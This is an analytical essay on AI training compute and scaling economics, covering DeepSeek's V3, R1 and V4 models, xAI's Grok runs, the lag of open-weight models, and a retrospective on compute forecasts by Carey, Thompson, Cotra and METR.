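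The reported hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for a run like V3's from standard formulas, and concludes that DeepSeek's design does not evade earlier scaling laws. However, this checks only the length of the run, and V3 performed unusually well for its compute. As *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out, Meta needed 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is eleven times the hours reported for V3. V3 came out five months later and scored 4 ECI points higher.

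To make R1, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI estimates that this stage added about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6%, to V3's training compute and raised the ECI score by almost 7 points. R1 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which came out a month later and used more than a hundred times as much compute.

It is less clear that a shortage of chips kept V3's run small. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that bans on chip shipments, never money, were the company's problem, but Amodei argues in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. He cites a report, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. V3's cluster would be only 4% of that stock, so 50,000 chips of the same speed could have completed a run 24 times as large, or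 about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in the same time. Some of the chips were slower at training, and DeepSeek needed others for research and for serving users. But if the report is roughly right, export controls do not explain why V3 used so little compute.

DeepSeek's later statements give more support to the idea that it wanted larger runs. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company attributes its model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" and plans to scale up pre-training. It did so with V4-Pro in April 2026. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 2.9 times V3's compute after 16 months, or growth of about 2.2× a year, which is half the frontier's long-run rate. Either scarce chips or a decision to use compute for other work would explain the slower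 growth.

DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4-Flash, at the same time. The pair allows a rare comparison between models of different sizes from one developer on one date:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Knowledge tests | lower | higher |
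| Reasoning tests | comparable, if it is given more time to think | comparable |
| Agent tasks (multi-step work with tools) | equal on several tests, behind on the hardest | higher on the hardest |

The claim that new levels of frontier performance needed the compute first spent on them holds here for knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. For reasoning, V4-Flash could make up for having only a quarter of the training compute by using more compute when answering. DeepSeek ran these evaluations itself, but it had no obvious reason to favour one of its models over the other.

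The compute required soon fell, even for knowledge. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek reported that the new model's pre-trained version matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model was trained on 45 trillion tokens and activates 16 billion parameters when generating text, so the formula gives 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's compute. DeepSeek acknowledges that the finished model still trails "giant" models in scientific work that needs expert knowledge, and calls it a starting point for further scaling.

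### Amodei's reinvestment argument

Amodei argued in his essay that AI would not need fewer chips, contrary to what many people concluded when DeepSeek's low costs became widely known. Suppose a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that makes training twice as efficient lets a company reach 60% for $50 million. On the same curve, the company could instead spend the full $100 million and reach about 66%, since each doubling of compute adds 20 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 6 points. Amodei expects companies to choose the better model because more intelligent systems are so valuable.

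The argument depends on those six points being worth at least $50 million to the company, which scaling laws cannot establish. Amodei writes in one place that companies use the savings to make smarter models "for the same huge cost", as the toy model predicts under a binding budget or logarithmic value. Elsewhere he writes that efficiency typically causes them to spend more, which requires returns that level off more slowly. Both times he treats the company's money as the limit, so his argument combines the return companies expect with the money they have available.

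He considered V3 an ordinary point on an existing trend. If the cost of a given level of performance fell fourfold a year, and V3 was behind the leading American models by a further factor of two, V3 should have cost about an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few" tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek reported.

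Amodei has a direct interest in this question because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he says his essay is mainly meant to defend export controls on chips. Those controls would matter much less if better methods let a Chinese company manage with few chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has the opposite interest, since his company would gain if the controls ended. What companies did afterwards is better evidence than either man's account.

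DeepSeek's behaviour fits the reinvestment argument. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests of the pre-trained models and took less compute. DeepSeek could have stopped there if it only wanted to save money, but it also used almost four times as much compute on V4-Pro. It used efficiency gains in running its models to offer much longer inputs, which it expects to allow more reasoning per answer. OpenAI's behaviour fits only if we count all R&D, because GPT-5's final training run shrank while projected spending on R&D compute nearly doubled. The argument therefore predicts a company's total spending better than the size of its next training run.

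### xAI's very large runs

xAI is the clearest case of plentiful compute. Amodei's comparison with DeepSeek implies that its Colossus cluster had 100,000 to 150,000 chips in early 2025. As the availability reading predicts, xAI soon made the two largest training runs then known, with the possible exception of GPT-4.5, whose estimated compute is slightly above Grok 3's.

Grok 3 did not lead the index at its release. OpenAI's o1, available since December, scored 142.8, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.9 with a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Grok 3 version in the index answers without extended reasoning. Among models of that kind, it did lead, scoring 6 points more than DeepSeek's V3 with 106 times the compute. DeepSeek gained slightly more by adding 6% to V3's training to make R1. xAI's Grok 3 mini, a smaller model that does use extended reasoning,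 scored 141.2, two points above Grok 3.

Grok 4 took the top score in July 2025 with 147.4, just ahead of the 147.3 scored by OpenAI's o3, which had been on sale for almost three months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and GPT-5 overtook it within a month.

So abundant compute brought xAI level with the leading developers but not clearly ahead of them. xAI may have needed large runs to make up for less efficient methods, or it might have come close with much less compute and used the chips because it had them. Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 3 mini doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in their use of reasoning and there is no compute estimate for Grok 3 mini.

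The largest training runs often did not produce the best models in this period. Epoch AI observes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals. A chart of the largest runs therefore overstates how much compute developers used to advance the frontier in 2025.

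The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from post-training, but that more compute in pre-training still makes models better.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. Many of the best come from Chinese developers with much less compute than the leading American developers, so the time these models take to catch up with the American ones indicates how long it takes before smaller training runs can reach the same performance.

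Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To meet this test, the open model had to score higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the test scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a three-month lag.

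The four-month figure is probably low. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models unreleased. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on newer tests, 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

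Another index shows a similar gap for a single pair of models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of both, so the time taken to match one closed model can understate how far open models are behind the frontier.

A low-compute model that matches an older one shows that the older model's compute is no longer necessary, but not that anyone could have reached that level first with so little. Later developers learn from earlier ones, and R1 came four months after o1-preview had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning.

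In fact, the lag is so short that ordinary progress in methods has trouble explaining it. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of g each year, then

lag in years = ln R / ln g

Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its score was within the margin of error of GPT-5's from less than six months earlier, and it used about an eleventh of the compute. The formula holds only if g is about 170, far above the best guess of 10× a year in Epoch AI's review of efficiency studies. Moonshot may have benefited from other developers' models, or the tests may overstate how capable open models are. GPT-5 may also have used less compute than estimated. If it used a third of the estimate, g falls to about 17, which is within the review's range.

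Some open models come from developers with plenty of compute. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly twice as much as GPT-4, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it still took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models with equal scores may also not be equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration. However, they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made closed models profitable.

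### How much the cases can support

These cases are few and not independent. GPT-5, R1 and Grok 4 all reflect the arrival of reasoning models within about a year. With that change, post-training needed unusually little compute for its results, so the change favoured companies that used post-training early over companies that made large pre-training runs. A period without such a change might have favoured xAI.

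Errors in the compute estimates affect some comparisons much more than others. Epoch AI gives its speculative estimates a 31-fold margin either way, so on this evidence alone GPT-5's compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4.5's estimate. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because of what it knows about OpenAI's strategy and schedule. It is much more certain that R1 used less than GPT-4.5. Even with R1 at the top of its interval and GPT-4.5 at the bottom of its own, GPT-4.5 used more than three times as much compute.

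But DeepSeek was following OpenAI when it made R1, so R1's low compute may depend on what OpenAI had already spent. GPT-5 and Grok 4 are a better test of how much compute a new level of capability needed, because both came from companies at the frontier, although their compute figures are speculative. Comparing DeepSeek's two V4 models avoids both problems, since DeepSeek published their sizes and training data and made them with similar methods at the same time. But their compute differs only fourfold, and neither was the best model in the world when it came out.

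## Forecasts made from each reading and how they turned out

Forecasters who think training compute follows the supply of chips and money ask when these will run out, while those who think better models require a certain amount of compute estimate that amount and its cost. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### When the money would run out

In July 2018, Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to continue the compute trend that OpenAI had just published. He assumed that compute would double every 3.5 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million, including trial runs.

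He then needed a ceiling. For a company he chose $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on all their research and development in a year. For the US government he chose $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took. A company's costs could therefore rise 2,000-fold, or by 3.3 factors of ten, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government could keep up for 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, which is how Carey arrived at the ten-year outer limit that Garfinkel cited. (A slip in the way he combines the two growth rates makes these periods 7–9% too long, which hardly matters.)

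Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the same trend until it reached two larger limits, total US GDP and the supply of chips. They estimated that supply at 35 million AI accelerators reaching data centres each year, each lasting three years.

| Limit | Date at which the 2012–2018 trend would reach it |
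|---|---|
| $20 billion for one run (Carey, company) | early 2022 to early 2023 |
| $200 billion for one run (Carey, government) | 2023 to 2024 |
| The same, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | late 2026 to late 2028 |
| Every data-centre accelerator, for three years (Lohn and Musser) | December 2025 |
| US GDP (Lohn and Musser) | June 2026 to May 2027 |

The later dates depend very little on prices or chip counts. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the cost of a training run would pass GDP only 11 months later than with constant prices. If Lohn and Musser's estimate of the chip supply were wrong by a factor of ten, the date of the limit would move by a year. They probably did overestimate the supply. Their figures imply about 105 million accelerators by the end of 2022. By Epoch AI's count, that is nearly three times the computing power of all the AI chips that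 manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

### How the trend broke

The trend broke before it reached any of these limits. A spring 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, compared OpenAI's chart with the largest experiments since. It found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. A run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

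After the break, compute grew far more slowly than OpenAI had forecast. Brockman had told Congress in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years with proven hardware, which Carey called a bold prediction. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute would grow about 145,000-fold in five years. GPT-4, the largest model known by mid-2023, had used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

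But 130-fold is still a lot of growth, so a forecast that the lull was a permanent halt would also have been wrong. GPT-4 came out two years after the forum post and used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it cost roughly $40–80 million, so the price given in the post was also too high.

The growth rate was the input that mattered most. Suppose we keep Carey's starting cost and his company ceiling but let costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found:

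ln(2,000) / ln(2.4) ≈ 8.7 years

A company would then reach $20 billion in early 2027 instead of 2022, or in late 2029 if the projection starts from Grok 4, which cost around $500 million in 2025. So compute could keep growing past the date when Carey expected companies to drop out, because it grew more slowly than he assumed.

The spending ceiling has also turned out to be flexible. Carey based it on 2018 research budgets, but OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a figure that covers research, training and serving customers. A company's budget depends partly on what it expects to earn, so a forecaster can't determine the maximum from last year's accounts.

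Carey said that his figures were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. As an upper bound, his forecast has held. But this only weakly supports the availability reading, because the fast trend broke when the largest run cost around $10 million, and a big company could have paid 2,000 times as much. Something other than the total amount of money available must have held developers back, perhaps the difficulty of building large clusters, as Epoch AI suggests, or doubt that a larger run would be worth the money.

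Lohn and Musser had already noticed the break. They calculated that a trillion-parameter model released in October 2021 would have been a year behind the trend line. They concluded that growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly", which is what happened. They also guessed that GPT-4 would have 100 times GPT-3's parameters and need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about half that much compute, so the guess was good, although it assumed a model size that OpenAI has never confirmed.

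Their practical advice has held up less well. They expected future progress to come far more from efficiency, and from adapting existing models to particular uses, than from massive increases in compute. They thought the main obstacle to larger training runs was arguably the traffic between chips, and gave the example of MT-NLG, a 2021 model trained on 4,480 chips. Less than four years later, Grok 4 was trained with almost 600 times as much compute as MT-NLG, and by 2026 OpenAI was training on more than 100,000 chips. Efficiency did improve a great deal, but developers kept increasing compute as well.

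A newer forecast from Epoch AI includes no ceiling. It extrapolates current trends to around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first date is close, but outsiders may have trouble counting the models because developers now disclose so little about their training runs.

### The price of a lower error rate

The best-known forecast from the requirement side is about test scores. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers in five fields and asked how error had fallen as compute rose. For ImageNet they had enough data to fit a line through the logarithms:

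log(1/error) = constant + 0.11 · log(compute)

Equivalently, compute grows as the ninth power of performance, defined as 1/error. Halving the error therefore takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much compute.

Thompson and colleagues compared the ninth-power growth in compute they had observed with a theoretical minimum. Error can fall at best with the square root of the number of examples, so doubling performance, meaning halving the error, takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters has to grow with the data, it also rises fourfold. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises 16-fold, or as the fourth power of performance. Because the observed exponent was nine rather than four, they had some hope that better methods existed.

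They then extended the fitted lines to lower error rates and priced the results on the hardware of the day. In 2022 they published a revision with more papers and newer scores. The two versions make it possible to see how such a forecast ages:

| Test and error rate | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best error so far | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet, 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP, $100 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion |
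| ImageNet, 1% | 10³⁷ FLOP, $10²⁰ | 10³³ FLOP, $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO (finding objects in pictures), best error so far | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| MS COCO, 30% | 10³² FLOP, $10¹⁵ | 10²³ FLOP, $1 million |

Thompson and colleagues took the table as a sign of how much methods would have to improve, and did not expect anyone to pay these prices. They warned in the abstract that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable. No model had reached any of the targets by the time of the revision.

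The estimated compute for 5% error on ImageNet fell by a factor of about 100 in two years, or about 200 before rounding. A fall in the compute needed for a fixed task explains only part of this. The 2020 figure corresponds to an exponent of about 14, which came from data on chips and training time, and the 2022 figure to 10.8. Refitting the line therefore cut the estimate about 14-fold without any such fall. The other factor of 14 arose because models now reached 9.0% error with roughly the compute that the first version had assigned to 11.5%. Even that is more than Thompson and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress, which is tenfold in three years, or 4.6-fold in two. This split is rough because the published figures are rounded to powers of ten.

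For MS COCO, the estimate fell a billionfold, far more than any measured rate of algorithmic progress could explain. The first version found that compute grew with about the 50th power of performance, because its models used much more hardware for small improvements. The revision fitted 20 models and found an exponent of 16. Raising a ratio to the 50th power gives an enormous number, and a modest correction to the exponent removes most of it.

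The choice of curve matters nearly as much. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which compute grows exponentially as error falls. It matched the existing data about as well, but estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸. Neither curve includes a minimum error rate, so both would give a compute estimate for reaching 1% error even if more than 1% of the photographs had wrong labels.

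Forecasters could rely on controlled experiments instead, but Thompson and colleagues argue in the revision that these can be too optimistic. Researchers often take a good large model and shrink it, and if the small versions are poor, error appears to fall steeply as compute grows. NASNet, a family of image classifiers, seems to scale much better than the field as a whole. Extending its trend line to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the best real result. Since nobody had built such a model, they suspect that the trend does not hold. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from small models, but it doesn't apply to experiments that only compare methods within the range tested.

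The requirement forecast was also wrong about what people would pay. The revised target of 5% takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI used more than that on Grok 3 less than three years later. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, a tenth of the projected price. Companies used the compute for language models, presumably because a better image classifier would not have earned back the cost. This suggests that developers chose which requirements to try to meet based on expected return, which fits neither a fixed requirement nor a fixed budget.

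### A falling requirement and a growing budget

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put both sides into one model. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In simplified form, her model dates its arrival to the first year in which

spending × computation per dollar ≥ requirement with 2020 methods ÷ efficiency gained since 2020

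Cotra's forecast compares the compute expected to be available with the compute required, which falls each year. For the requirement, she used several estimates from biology, such as the compute of a human brain, and divided her probability among them. According to Epoch AI, she gave a 10% probability to all of them being far too low. The median date for available compute to reach the requirement was in the early 2050s.

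She wrote that efficiency was the part she had studied least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. For transformative AI she assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet but could not yet train a transformative model and measure how much compute a new method saved. She added that such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

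In February 2026, Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox of the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computation. She had left out the lengthening of training runs, and her rate of efficiency gain was far too low, at about 1.3× a year against Epoch AI's 3×. Together these errors gave growth in effective compute of 3.6× a year, when the later figure is 10.7×. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. (Another update puts the growth expected by a later version of the model at only about 2.5×, which would make the error larger.)

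Faster growth in effective compute brings the forecast date forward. Alexander describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude between the models of 2020 and the requirement. Effective compute takes 22 years to grow by that much at 3.6× a year, and under 12 years at 10.7×. Cotra's median is later than this calculation suggests because she assumed the growth rates would level off. When Crox put the newer rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

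Alexander is judging the forecast by what people now expect, since no one can yet check when transformative AI arrives. Only the inputs have had a real test, and one of the "actual" values, the 3× for efficiency progress, is uncertain because it comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models, which has a very wide interval. The rate is still a large source of uncertainty. In Tadepalli's 2026 model of whether AI research could accelerate by itself, it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

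Alexander attributes Cotra's error to the choice of test. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and progress looks faster on harder tasks. The retraining experiments support a related explanation, that much of the efficiency gain appears only in larger runs. If so, Cotra's inputs were not independent. Efficiency would have risen quickly partly because developers were spending as much as she predicted, and with smaller budgets the increase might have been closer to her 1.3×.

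Cotra's biological estimates mattered less than the critics who attacked them expected. Some are very strange, such as the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, but the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and Alexander finds that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had made the more useful criticism that Cotra entered efficiency and prices into the model as single values, so its range of dates was too narrow.

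### If compute grows more slowly

What to expect if growth in compute slows depends on the same link between compute and efficiency. Recent forecasts measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes at 50% reliability, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A working month is about eight doublings longer, so if that rate continued, horizons would reach a working month 4.8 years after o1.

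METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also expected AI systems to speed up research once their horizons reached tens of hours. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts a larger slowdown. In its model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that the growth of horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, one-month horizons at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

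A short calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose compute has grown 4.5× a year and efficiency 3×, so that effective compute has grown 13.5× a year, and suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. Now let compute growth slow to 2.1× a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency keeps growing 3× a year, effective compute grows about 6.4× a year, or 71% of the old logarithmic rate, and the eight doublings take about 6.7 years instead of 4.8. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, to 1.7× a year, effective compute grows at half the old logarithmic rate and the doublings take 9.6 years.

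| Efficiency gains | Compute grows 4.5× a year | Compute grows 2.1× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 4.8 years | 6.7 years | 11 years |
| Half dependent on its growth | 4.8 years | 7.9 years | 23 years |
| Wholly dependent on its growth | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | never |

The first column is the same in every row, so the years of steady growth don't show which row is right. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates will look proportional while those rates hold. Whitfill and colleagues derive their result by assuming that compute drives algorithmic progress, and they describe their experimental support for this as limited. The assumption also rules out AI systems continuing to improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Someone who thinks researchers can largely replace compute will prefer the top row.

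Later events have partly tested this. The largest known training run has not grown since July 2025, while Tadepalli cites METR's 2026 figures, which show time horizons doubling every four to seven months, at least as fast as the 218 days in the original extrapolation. If horizons follow the compute used in final training runs, their growth should have started to slow, unless a developer has secretly made much larger runs. If they follow all research and development compute, no slowdown would be expected, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still increasing their spending on it.
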